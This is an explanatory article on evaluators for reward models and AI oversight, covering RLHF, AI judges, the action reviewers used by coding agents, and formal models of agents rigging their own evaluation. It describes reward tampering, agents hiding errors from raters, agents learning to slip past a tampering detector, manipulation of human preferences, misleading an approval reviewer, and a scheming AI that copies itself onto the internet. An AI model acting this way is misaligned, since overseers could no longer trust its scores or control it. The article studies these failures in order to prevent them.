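# Disinterested and engaged evaluators for reward models and AI oversight

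## What it means for an evaluator to be disinterested or engaged

Developers train and supervise AI systems with evaluators, which score the behaviour of the system being judged, called the agent. An evaluator may be a person, a model trained to imitate people's judgments, or a general-purpose language model following written instructions. A disinterested evaluator looks only at what the agent produced, while an engaged one also considers what the agent was trying to do, why it acted as it did and how much it has improved. The choice between them affects how much the agent learns from the feedback and how easily it can earn a good score without deserving it.

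An online shop has been charging some customers twice, and the programmer in charge asks a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands) to fix it. The agent returns a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the shop's automated tests pass. The programmer, who asked for the fix and followed the work, could score the patch herself. An outside contractor who has never seen the shop could score it from the request and the patch alone. A second model could also score it. OpenAI, for example, has trained a dedicated code reviewer, and every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside the company gets an automatic review. Finally, the agent could score its own patch.

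Four competent evaluators might still give four different scores. The programmer knows that refunds run through the same function and also wants to go home, while the contractor has neither that knowledge nor that wish.

### How developers use evaluators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that made ChatGPT possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

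The human part consists mostly of comparisons, because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. Someone asked a chatbot for the name of the South African president. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking a recent source, and the rater preferred the second. To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the hidden scores of two answers to the same request, then

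P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer leaves these probabilities unchanged. The comparisons can therefore establish that one patch beats another, but not that either is good enough to ship. The raters' position also carries over to the reward model. If the contractors who compared patches never ran the code, a reward model trained on their choices can score working code highly only by its outward signs.

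In the last step the developers change the agent's policy, which is its current way of choosing actions, so as to maximise

average score − τ × (distance from the starting policy)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the distance. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, Liu and colleagues warn, the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses and not get any better.

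Manipulability is how far an agent can raise its score without behaving better. Ordinary unreliability, such as a contractor misreading one patch in ten at random, adds noise that slows learning without pushing the agent in any particular direction. But if the contractor always gives higher scores to patches with long, confident explanations, the agent can learn to write such explanations instead of better patches. It needs no intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scored well. The penalty limits how far the policy can move towards exploiting such a weakness, but doesn't remove the weakness itself.

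Human raters are expensive, and on some tasks they can no longer follow what the best models do. Developers therefore also use AI judges, which are language models prompted to score or approve their own output or another model's. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, trace the idea to a 2022 project that trained a reward model on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. In some later projects, an off-the-shelf language model assigns the reward directly during training.

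If a program can check the answer, as the shop's tests partly can, it can supply the reward. For more open-ended work, many developers now write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the evaluator to apply. An AI judge assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge. A rubric for the patch might ask whether the double charge has stopped and whether refunds still work. The evaluator may score only the finished result or each step. Scoring only the result is simpler, but it can reward a right answer that the agent reached by faulty reasoning.

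Evaluators are also used after training, when an AI overseer approves or blocks an agent's actions before they run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and by default it has to ask the user before it does anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which a separate model decides. In the paper's illustration of use inside the company, 10,000 actions produced 720 requests to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Overseers can also be manipulated, to get an approval rather than a high score. OpenAI's testers were able to mislead the reviewer into approving commands in some cases.

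Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar overseer, a classifier that stands in for the human approver, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that it had made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers.

### Four senses of "engaged"

A disinterested evaluator gains or loses nothing by its verdict and judges from outside the agent's point of view. An evaluator can be engaged in four ways, which do not have to go together. For example, a rater on a flat fee who chats with a model takes part in the interaction but has no stake in the rating, while a company can have a stake in scoring a rival's model without taking part. Evidence that one kind of engagement helps or harms is therefore weak evidence about the others. "Disinterested" and "engaged" are not standard technical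 terms in machine learning. Researchers study the same contrasts under names such as self-preference, process supervision, policy-dependent feedback and sycophancy, and seldom connect them.

The programmer has a stake in the verdict, meaning that she, or something she is tied to, gains or loses by it. She will have to answer for the next double charge, so she has a reason to read the payment code closely, but she also wants the job finished today, which gives her a reason to rush. People with a stake may know more, because they learn about what affects them, but they also hope for a particular verdict.

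Having a stake in the outcome does not guarantee that an evaluator pays attention. Claude Code users, whose own files are at risk, accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention after enough of them. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests are harmless and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves an even larger share of the ones it reviews, so this example depends mainly on Anthropic's report.

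An agent that grades its own patch has a more troubling stake in the grade when it feeds back into the agent's training. Trębacz and colleagues see a reason to separate the roles even when it doesn't. OpenAI trains its main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. A separate reviewer from the same company may still share the agent's habits, so separating the roles removes one source of partiality but perhaps not all of them.

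An evaluator can also engage with the agent's aims and reasons. Suppose the patch makes the tests pass by hiding duplicate charges from the log that the tests read. An evaluator who asks what the agent was trying to do is more likely to recognize that the patch isn't a repair. The evaluator is also more likely to see whether the agent deliberately avoided the problem or made an honest mistake, which calls for a different correction. But most of the evidence about the agent's reasons comes from the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its classifier sees the record, because the agent might write something like "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" and persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

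Anthropic's classifier still reads the user's messages, and OpenAI's reviewer also weighs the user's intent. When Anthropic tried a version that saw only the agent's commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. An evaluator can therefore take full account of what the user wanted while disregarding the agent's arguments for its own actions, so a claim that evaluators should "consider intent" needs to specify whether it means the user's intent or the agent's.

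The third kind of engagement is adapting to the agent's current skill. A programmer training a new agent might praise a patch that merely changes the right file, then reject the same patch a month later. The advantage is clearest for a weak agent, because under a fixed pass mark, an agent that fails everything gets the same score for a near miss as for nonsense and can't learn from the difference.

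Some AI evaluators already adapt to the model they evaluate. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that several research groups generate rubrics from the current outputs of the model in training. Zhong and colleagues describe another approach, which credits a step for progress, measured by how much the step changes the chance of a correct final answer. Developers can estimate that chance by letting a model finish the task many times from the same point. Suppose they use the agent itself, and it would complete the repair in three tries out of ten before a certain step and in six out of ten after it. The step then earns 0.3. The same step earns nothing for a stronger agent that would succeed nine times out of ten either way.

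Feedback like this is policy-dependent, which means that the score for an action changes with how well the agent has been behaving. Because the evaluator no longer applies a fixed standard, scores alone don't show how much the agent has improved. Under some versions, an agent could also benefit from having appeared less able than it is, because lower expectations are easier to exceed.

Finally, the programmer has taken part in the work. Over an afternoon she answered the agent's questions, rejected one approach and suggested another. She knows which of her instructions the agent ignored, which the contractor could learn only from a full record. But the patch she will score is now partly her own work, and everything the agent wrote that afternoon, including any praise for her suggestions, has already influenced her. Users who rate their own chats with a chatbot are in the same position.

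An overseer can also gradually become a participant in the work it oversees. OpenAI's reviewer explains why it denies an action, and the coding agent then finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. These explanations are good feedback, but they could also help the agent learn by trial and error what the reviewer will allow. OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer and halts the run after repeated denials. Anthropic's system stops the agent after three denials in a row or twenty in total, and hands the decision to a person if one is available.

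### Disinterested does not mean uninformed

In the opening case the contractor is both disinterested and ignorant, so the two are easy to confuse. Moral philosophers have described judges who have no stake but do know the agent's mind. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), has people judge their own conduct as a "fair and impartial spectator" would. This spectator approves only after entering into the motives behind the act, but weighs competing interests as a third person "who has no particular connexion with either" party. Smith also saw what is wrong with a manipulated verdict. A man who has bribed all the judges may win his lawsuit, but winning doesn't assure him that he was in the right.

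Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952) is an extreme case of this combination. It knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all vividly, and is disinterested and dispassionate. Firth granted that any plausible description of it would partly describe God. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe objects that people could hardly find out how such a being would react. Ben-Moshe prefers Smith's spectator, whose standpoint people can build from their ordinary experience of judging one another.

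Even Smith's standard may be too high for people to meet. Sivertsen (2019), in *On the Practical Impossibility of Being Both Well-Informed and Impartial*, starts from Fonna Forman's objection that friends know us well but indulge us, while strangers are impartial but know little about us. Sivertsen argues that learning about a stranger from a distance doesn't solve this problem, because picturing someone's situation in detail makes that person feel closer, and closeness makes us partial.

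Experiments are needed to show whether AI judges have the same weakness. Developers can at least control what an evaluator sees separately from what depends on its verdict. The contractor could receive the shop's whole bug history and still earn the same fee whatever he decides. But an evaluator with no stake in the verdict can still misunderstand the case. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let about nine of them (17%) through. The sample is small, but in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous and was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

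## Formal models of agents that can influence their own evaluation

An evaluator's mistakes matter more when the agent can cause them. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such agents, and the models differ in how the agent gets an undeserved score. The agent may choose whom to ask, interfere with the recorded score, change what the evaluator wants, or hide part of its work. In one model it needs to do none of these, because the evaluator benefits from passing it. These models can establish that an incentive exists under stated assumptions, but finding out how often real systems act on it requires experiments.

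### Choosing whom to ask

Developers usually train a reward model first and optimise the agent against it afterwards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that do both at once, so that an agent's behaviour can affect what it learns to aim for. In the paper's running example, a child who can't decide between two careers asks one parent, and the answer becomes the child's goal. The goal of being a banker is easy to satisfy and brings a reward of 10, while the goal of being a doctor brings only 1.

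Suppose the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother brings a reward of 10 and asking the father brings 1, so a child who maximises reward asks the mother. The child has then chosen its own goal by choosing whom to ask, even though it deceives neither parent and the example gives neither a stake in the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. Let h stand for everything the agent does and observes, π for its policy, and P(R | h) for the probability that the process settles on the reward function R after h. The process is unriggable if

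Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

comes out the same for every policy π, starting from any point in the process. In words, the agent's behaviour can't change which reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with. The child's way of learning fails this test, since asking the mother yields the banker's reward function and asking the father yields the doctor's.

Now suppose that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the average is the same whomever the child asks, and the process is unriggable. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice still decides the outcome. A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the state of the world, μ, fixes how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's experience only provides evidence about μ:

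P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The condition holds if the parents always agree, because asking either one only reveals which world the child is in. It can't hold if they may disagree. In a world where the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of a different goal depending on which parent it asks, so the goal depends on the child's choice as well as on the world.

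A chess example shows why the weaker condition isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may press a switch that swaps the rewards but not the sides. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward is for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent presses the switch, because it can then earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

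A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child who knows both answers loses 1 point of reward for asking the mother, whichever career it ends up wanting. By the banker's standard, asking the mother is now worth 9 and asking the father 10. By the doctor's standard, asking the mother is worth 0 and asking the father 1. Asking the father is better by both standards, but the child still asks the mother, because it will then judge the result as a would-be banker and get 9. If it asked the father, it would judge the result as a would-be doctor and get 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable processes never lead an optimal agent to sacrifice reward in this way, and that every riggable process would do so under some relabelling of its reward functions.

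They also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and an agent asks a parent by walking to that parent's square. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Until it asked, it treated the two goals as equally likely, so it valued walking straight to the banker's money at 4.9 (half of 10, less 0.1 for one step). By the correct standard, the walk was worth −0.1. An evaluator who waits for the agent to ask may therefore never hear about cases where the answer would lower the reward the agent expects.

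Their remedy is to tie the standard to what would have happened without the agent's interference. A developer could tell the agent to pursue the goal that someone would have written down had the agent stayed switched off. The agent could still forge a note, but it would learn nothing from the forgery about what that person would have written. In the grid world, an agent that pursued whatever the mother would have said had it followed a fixed default route went straight for the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews a related line of work based on causal diagrams, lists this kind of counterfactual evaluation as one of two designs that remove the incentive to tamper. The other is an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would change that function.

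This protection is hard to get in practice. Developers would have to define in advance what counts as asking and whose answer counts, and Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. A programmer who revises her criteria after an afternoon with the agent is modifying such a process. Some of her revisions may be sound, for example if she has learned that refunds run through the same function. The conditions allow for learning such facts, but checking that the conditions hold would require knowing how she would have revised her criteria after every other afternoon the agent could have given her. The model also treats the parents as fixed sources of answers, so it doesn't cover how the agent might persuade one of them to change their answer.

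### Scoring an action other than the one taken

An agent can also interfere with the score on its way into training, without changing the evaluator's standard. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method that removes the benefit of doing this, at least for one simple kind of interference. The method uses approval, a score for an action that already accounts for the action's likely consequences. Training therefore only has to favour the action with the highest approval at each step.

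Let δ(k) be the evaluator's honest approval of an action k in the current situation. Let c(a) be the amount by which the agent's actual move, a, shifts the next recorded score. For most moves c(a) is zero, but pressing a button that inflates every score might make it 10. The recorded score is then

δ(k) + c(a)

Ordinary training asks the evaluator about the move the agent has just made, so k and a are the same action. A tampering action then collects the benefit of its own tampering. Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out a, and the evaluator scores k. Training then shifts the policy in proportion to

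[δ(k) + c(a)] · ∇ log π(k)

where ∇ log π(k) is the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to make k more likely. Because the two draws are independent, the average of this expression splits into two parts:

average of [δ(k) · ∇ log π(k)] + average of c(a) × average of ∇ log π(k)

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one. Making one action more likely therefore makes others less likely, and these adjustments cancel out in the weighted average. This leaves the update that the honest scores would have produced.

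For example, suppose the agent is equally likely to repair the shop's payment code, which has an approval of 1, or to press the inflating button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the recorded score. Under ordinary training, the repair scores 1 and the button scores 10, so the agent learns to press the button. Under decoupled approval, the agent presses the button half the time, which adds an average of 5 to the score of whichever action the evaluator is judging. The repair then averages 6 and the button 5, so the repair still leads by one point. The bonuses cancel only on average, so a few badly timed ones could still push the policy the wrong way for a while.

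Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks in the world stores the feedback, so an agent can corrupt it by pushing or throwing the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They tried two standard families of algorithms: policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, and Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

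| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

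The agent that could not reach its feedback still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, and the best decoupled agent tampered no more often than that. Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval. Decoupling then removed more than half of the remaining tampering. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from the gain due to approval, because an agent trained step by step on approval still tampers when it comes across an opportunity, and other tasks may offer more opportunities.

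In these experiments, the detector checked for tampering but the evaluator did not. When tested on a separate agent that had learned to tamper, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A detector's accuracy on old behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how reliable it will be as a training signal.

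The proof assumes that the evaluator's approval is accurate. In the experiments, a neural network with access to the true rewards supplied the approval, so the results don't show whether people could give accurate approval. Decoupling makes a person's job harder, because they have to imagine the results of an action the agent never took. Ideally, they would also adapt the score to the agent's current skill, so that it reflects what the agent would do next.

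The other main assumption is that tampering shifts the scores of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own scores. If an agent persuades a contractor that hiding duplicate charges from the log is good practice, the contractor will rate hiding them higher next time but won't rate a real repair any higher. The two terms then no longer separate, and the guarantee is lost. Persuasion often works this way, so the method is better suited to protecting the record of a judgment than the person who makes it.

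### Changing what the evaluator wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the person at each step t as having a cognitive state θ_t, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgments. The agent's actions can change this state as well as the rest of the world. The person may score the same event differently in different states, so the developers have to decide which score counts.

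In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob, as he is now, would score each showing at −100. After the first one he becomes a believer and would score each showing at +100. Three showings in a row then have three different totals:

- by Bob's initial preferences, −100 − 100 − 100 = −300
- by his preferences at each moment, −100 + 100 + 100 = +100
- by his final preferences, +100 + 100 + 100 = +300

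No policy is best by both Bobs' standards. An agent that maximises the second total will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later approval outweighs the initial objection. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time implicitly use this total. Using final preferences gives the agent even more latitude, since Bob's initial objection no longer counts and converting him is the better choice even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare the use of final preferences to standard RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or swayed them by sounding authoritative.

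Initial preferences look safest, because changing Bob's mind can't raise a score that his original preferences have already fixed, but if Bob starts out as a believer, the agent will keep him one and will convert him again if he recovers by chance. They can even give the agent a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores every step at −10.

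The programmer in the opening example faces a small version of this choice. If she writes down her criteria before the afternoon's work and scores the patch by them, the agent's praise for her suggestions can't change them, but neither can anything she learns that afternoon about how refunds work.

Shortening the agent's planning horizon helps only with some kinds of influence. An agent that looks one step ahead has no incentive to spend ten steps changing someone's tastes, but it may still serve clickbait, which earns reward immediately but loses trust later. An agent with a longer horizon would account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including a one-step horizon, the preferences the person would have developed without the agent, and a ban on changing preferences. Each either rewarded influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that the agent could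 do little.

The most careful of the eight accepts a policy only if every version of the person prefers it, or is at least indifferent, to having no AI system at all. In symbols, if EU_θ(π) is the total that the person in state θ would expect from policy π, then

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ

The agent then looks among the policies that pass for one where no other policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, as a good tutor's might be. In Bob's case it allows no influence, because the two versions of Bob disagree about everything the system can do.

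The model treats the person's possible states, and how the agent's actions change them, as known, but developers would have to estimate both. It also needs a clear definition of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and it can't directly represent a preference about how one's preferences should change. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe a harmful conversion or a welcome one, depending on the scenario they represent, so the mathematics can't determine which influence is legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on their work and agrees that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. It proposes treating the way people's evaluations develop as part of what an AI system should be aligned with.

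### Showing the evaluator only part of the work

An agent may be able to influence its evaluation without changing the evaluator if the evaluator can't see everything the agent does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a rater who compares two pieces of work from incomplete records. The rater infers what probably happened in each case and prefers the work that seems better on that basis.

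Let J be the true average value of a policy and J_obs its average value as the rater infers it from the record. RLHF trains the agent to maximise J_obs. The rater will overestimate some pieces of work, by an average of E⁺ across all of them, and underestimate others, by an average of E⁻. It follows that

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose a trained policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does but is actually worse. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Lang and colleagues call an increase in E⁺ deceptive inflation, and a decrease in E⁻ at the expense of real performance overjustification. They prove that such a policy must show at least one of the two, assuming that the same events always produce the same record.

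Both failures appear in a simple software task. An agent has to install a package that may fail to install, and the rater sees only the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the rater assumes that an agent whose log doesn't mention the package probably never tried to install it, the rater prefers that log to one showing an error, and training favours hiding errors. In a second version, a successful installation is silent. A suspicious rater takes the silence to mean that the agent skipped the step, so the agent learns to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

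A stricter rater isn't necessarily a better one. Even a disinterested rater can reward an agent for hiding problems by being too trusting, or for making a show of its work by being too suspicious. A rater who knew exactly how the agent tends to behave, and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, could give correct feedback without seeing any of the work. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic, but it suggests that knowing the agent can partly make up for not seeing what it did, which counts in favour of evaluators who take an interest in how an agent works.

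If developers know what the rater believes, they can correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four variants of the installation task. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three variants, while ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors because the rater's comparisons were consistent with more than one set of underlying values, and no amount of similar data could have distinguished between them. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons didn't determine the rater's values there either.

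In practice, developers don't know what raters believe, and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore represents a rater by the features they use to judge behaviour and how strongly they believe each feature is present. When the rater's only limitation is a restricted view, the paper advises developers to train the reward model on the same partial record the rater saw. If the reward model is instead trained on the full record with that rater's judgements, it learns not to penalise errors the rater couldn't see. A reward model trained on the partial record might later apply the rater's values correctly to a full record, though the paper presents this as a theoretical possibility.

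*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead models a game that gives a monitor an incentive to read an agent's full record. The monitor looks for deception and either makes an accusation or reports that it found none. A verifier, which doesn't change during training, checks the monitor's claim. The monitor receives c for a correct accusation, nothing for correctly reporting an honest record, and −c for anything else. A verified accusation also reduces the agent's reward by λ times the verifier's score.

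The monitor is an engaged evaluator in the first of the four senses, because it gains by finding fault. Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier, every equilibrium of the game is honest if λ is large enough for the expected penalty to exceed what the agent gains by deception. With an imperfect verifier, the result requires a stronger condition on the penalty and a verifier error below c/2. A right claim and a wrong one differ by at least c, so if the verifier misjudges each by less than c/2, the right claim still earns more.

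The experiments used language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In one task, the agents answered questions with access to a source of correct answers that they were forbidden to use. After ordinary training, the largest agent used the forbidden source on practically every question. It did so on 37% of questions when trained with a fixed monitor, and on none when the monitor trained alongside it. With the monitor that trained alongside it, the agent also answered 47% of questions correctly without cheating, compared with 35% with the fixed monitor. Under fixed monitoring, deception tended to fall at first and then rise again as the agent found wording that got past the monitor, as the apple-collecting agents got past the tampering detector.

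The monitor's stake helps only because a verifier with no stake checks its claims. In experiments without a simple test that the monitor's quotations appear in the record, the verifier accepted about half of the claims it should have rejected, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source almost every time. The theory also requires the verifier's error to stay within the limit in the worst case, including on records that an agent has written to confuse it, but the error rates that Li and colleagues report are averages.

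### When the evaluator gains by passing the agent

In the models so far, an undeserved pass benefits the agent at the evaluator's expense. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, consider evaluators with aims of their own. Their model has three parties: a subject, an evaluator, and a society that has delegated the evaluation. It describes a subject's situation as a state and sorts states into four sets:

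- R, the states the subject can reach with the effort available
- P, the states that pass the test
- I_e, the states the evaluator would like to pass
- I_s, the states society would like to pass

A subject can pass if some state is in both R and P. An evaluation is good if P matches I_s on the states that subjects are likely to reach.

Grade inflation shows how evaluation can go wrong when both the evaluator and the evaluated benefit from high marks. In a study of 200 American colleges and universities, the share of A grades rose from 15% in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students like high grades, lecturers who grade generously get better reviews from their students, and universities benefit when their graduates do well on the job market and grateful alumni donate. An analysis of only the evaluators and the students would reveal no problem, because the loss falls on others, such as employers who can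 no longer tell who excelled.

The programmer who wants to go home is in a similar position. A patch that stops the alerts until morning lies in R, P and, for that evening, I_e. The agent hasn't tricked her, and the customers aren't there to object. Decoupled approval wouldn't help, because the problem is her verdict itself, which the method delivers to the training process intact. Correcting for what she can't see wouldn't help either if she can see the fault and prefers to leave it until tomorrow. A company that grades an agent it sells also has an interest in a lenient test.

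Greater accuracy can even do harm when the evaluator has bad aims. Laufer and colleagues imagine a law firm that uses a round of golf to identify applicants from wealthy families. A strong applicant from a poor family takes golf lessons at law school and passes. By the usual definition she has manipulated the test, because the lessons raised her score without making her a better lawyer. But society wanted firms to hire strong lawyers, and a test that could detect the lessons would have rejected one. Whether manipulation is a loss therefore depends on whether the score was worth protecting.

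Individual raters can also have their own aims. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that people who label data for RLHF may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. A rater who cares how the finished model will behave may exaggerate a preference to pull the model further toward it. The survey covers training rules designed to remove the benefit of misreporting, but these trade off against the quality of the resulting policy. Older payment schemes from economics reward people for giving their true opinions, even when nobody can check the right answer.

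The three-party model classifies such conflicts better than it measures them. A state either belongs to a set or doesn't, so the model can't be used to calculate how far an evaluator with a given stake would lower its standard, or how large a penalty would stop it. Laufer and colleagues also acknowledge that society has no single set of aims, so the contents of I_s are open to dispute.

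## Arguments over whether an evaluator should judge the agent's reasons

Suppose two agents submit the same patch for the double charges. One wrote it to fix the fault, while the other first looked for a way to hide the charges and fixed them only because it concluded that the contractor would notice. An evaluator who scores only conduct gives both the same mark. Some researchers think scoring this way trains agents to behave well only when someone can check. Others think scoring the reasons would train agents to present good ones. The two camps often mean different things by an agent's reasons, either the explanation it writes or the internal computation that produced its choice, so an argument about one need not apply to the other.

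### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Steven Byrnes (2025) calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world, as game scores and RLHF reward models do. Byrnes argues that no such reward can separate "don't lie or steal" from "don't get caught lying or stealing". Evaluators miss some violations, and the agent keeps whatever it gained from those. Training therefore reinforces the first rule most of the time but the second rule always, so over many rounds the agent's motivation should settle on not getting caught.

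Some arithmetic shows what this argument needs. Suppose that hiding duplicate charges gains the agent g points if nobody notices and costs it L points if the contractor does. If the chance of detection is p, hiding them pays on average when

(1 − p) · g − p · L > 0, or equivalently p < g / (g + L)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. A contractor who catches a random nine cases in ten therefore leaves the agent no reason to hide anything. But a contractor who catches every case in nine parts of the code and none in the tenth has the same average, and an agent that knows which part the contractor doesn't read gains by cheating there. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the agent never incurs it. The argument therefore holds only if detection is imperfect and the agent can predict where it will fail.

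Byrnes draws a much larger conclusion: agents trained this way will eventually scheme, pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to do something terrible. In the main example, an AI in a laboratory secretly copies itself onto the internet, where the copy gathers money and computing power. The copy would help with almost any goal, from winning video games to writing a great scientific paper. Byrnes concedes that this part of the argument isn't airtight, since training often fails to find the highest-scoring strategy. The argument is mainly about future systems that learn through planning and reinforcement, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. It extends to language models only if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement learning rather than on imitating human text.

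Developers can try to deter cheating by staging a fake opportunity to cheat, called a honeypot, and penalising the agent for taking it. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check but doubts that they change what an agent wants. A prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts would still walk out if the guards were dead and the front door stood open, because the punishment taught him which attempts fail but did not remove his wish to escape.

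Another hope is that training will produce agents that follow the rules because "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that agents already learn exceptions when doing so increases their reward. A game-playing program can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that training rewards actions taken over a limited period, so power-seeking should become attractive only if it increases reward within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes answered that a planner's horizon need not match the length of its training history, and gave the example of a ten-year-old with a thirty-year career plan. Another reader expected the training period to grow, because many valuable tasks need long memory.

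The other dispute concerns AI assistants that help the evaluator. Byrnes had objected that they won't be perfect either. A commenter replied that they only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically, and complained that Byrnes was treating hostile AI as perfectly capable and only helpful AI as flawed. The arithmetic above supports the commenter, because random misses don't reward cheating. Byrnes accepted that assistants might stop an agent from drifting far, but maintained a narrower claim about what the agent would do if it were certain of escaping notice. Similarly, a child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go to outer space, and it is far easier to keep the child out of a rocket than to prevent the wish.

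There is good evidence that agents learn what their evaluator misses, as the apple-collecting agents did when they were trained against a tampering detector. The claim that small undetected violations lead to a general wish to escape control rests mostly on analogies with prisoners and children. Those analogies show that people, who have many other drives, can generalise in this way, but not how often training would produce the same result in an AI system.

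### When the action alone does not settle the score

Another argument for examining reasons is that accurate scoring may require it. This argument assumes nothing about what the agent wants. To score an action properly, an overseer may need to know everything the agent knows about how good the action is. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, calls this the informed oversight problem. His example is an agent that has to produce original art. An overseer can examine every inch of a painting and still not know whether it is original, because that depends on which other paintings the agent drew on.

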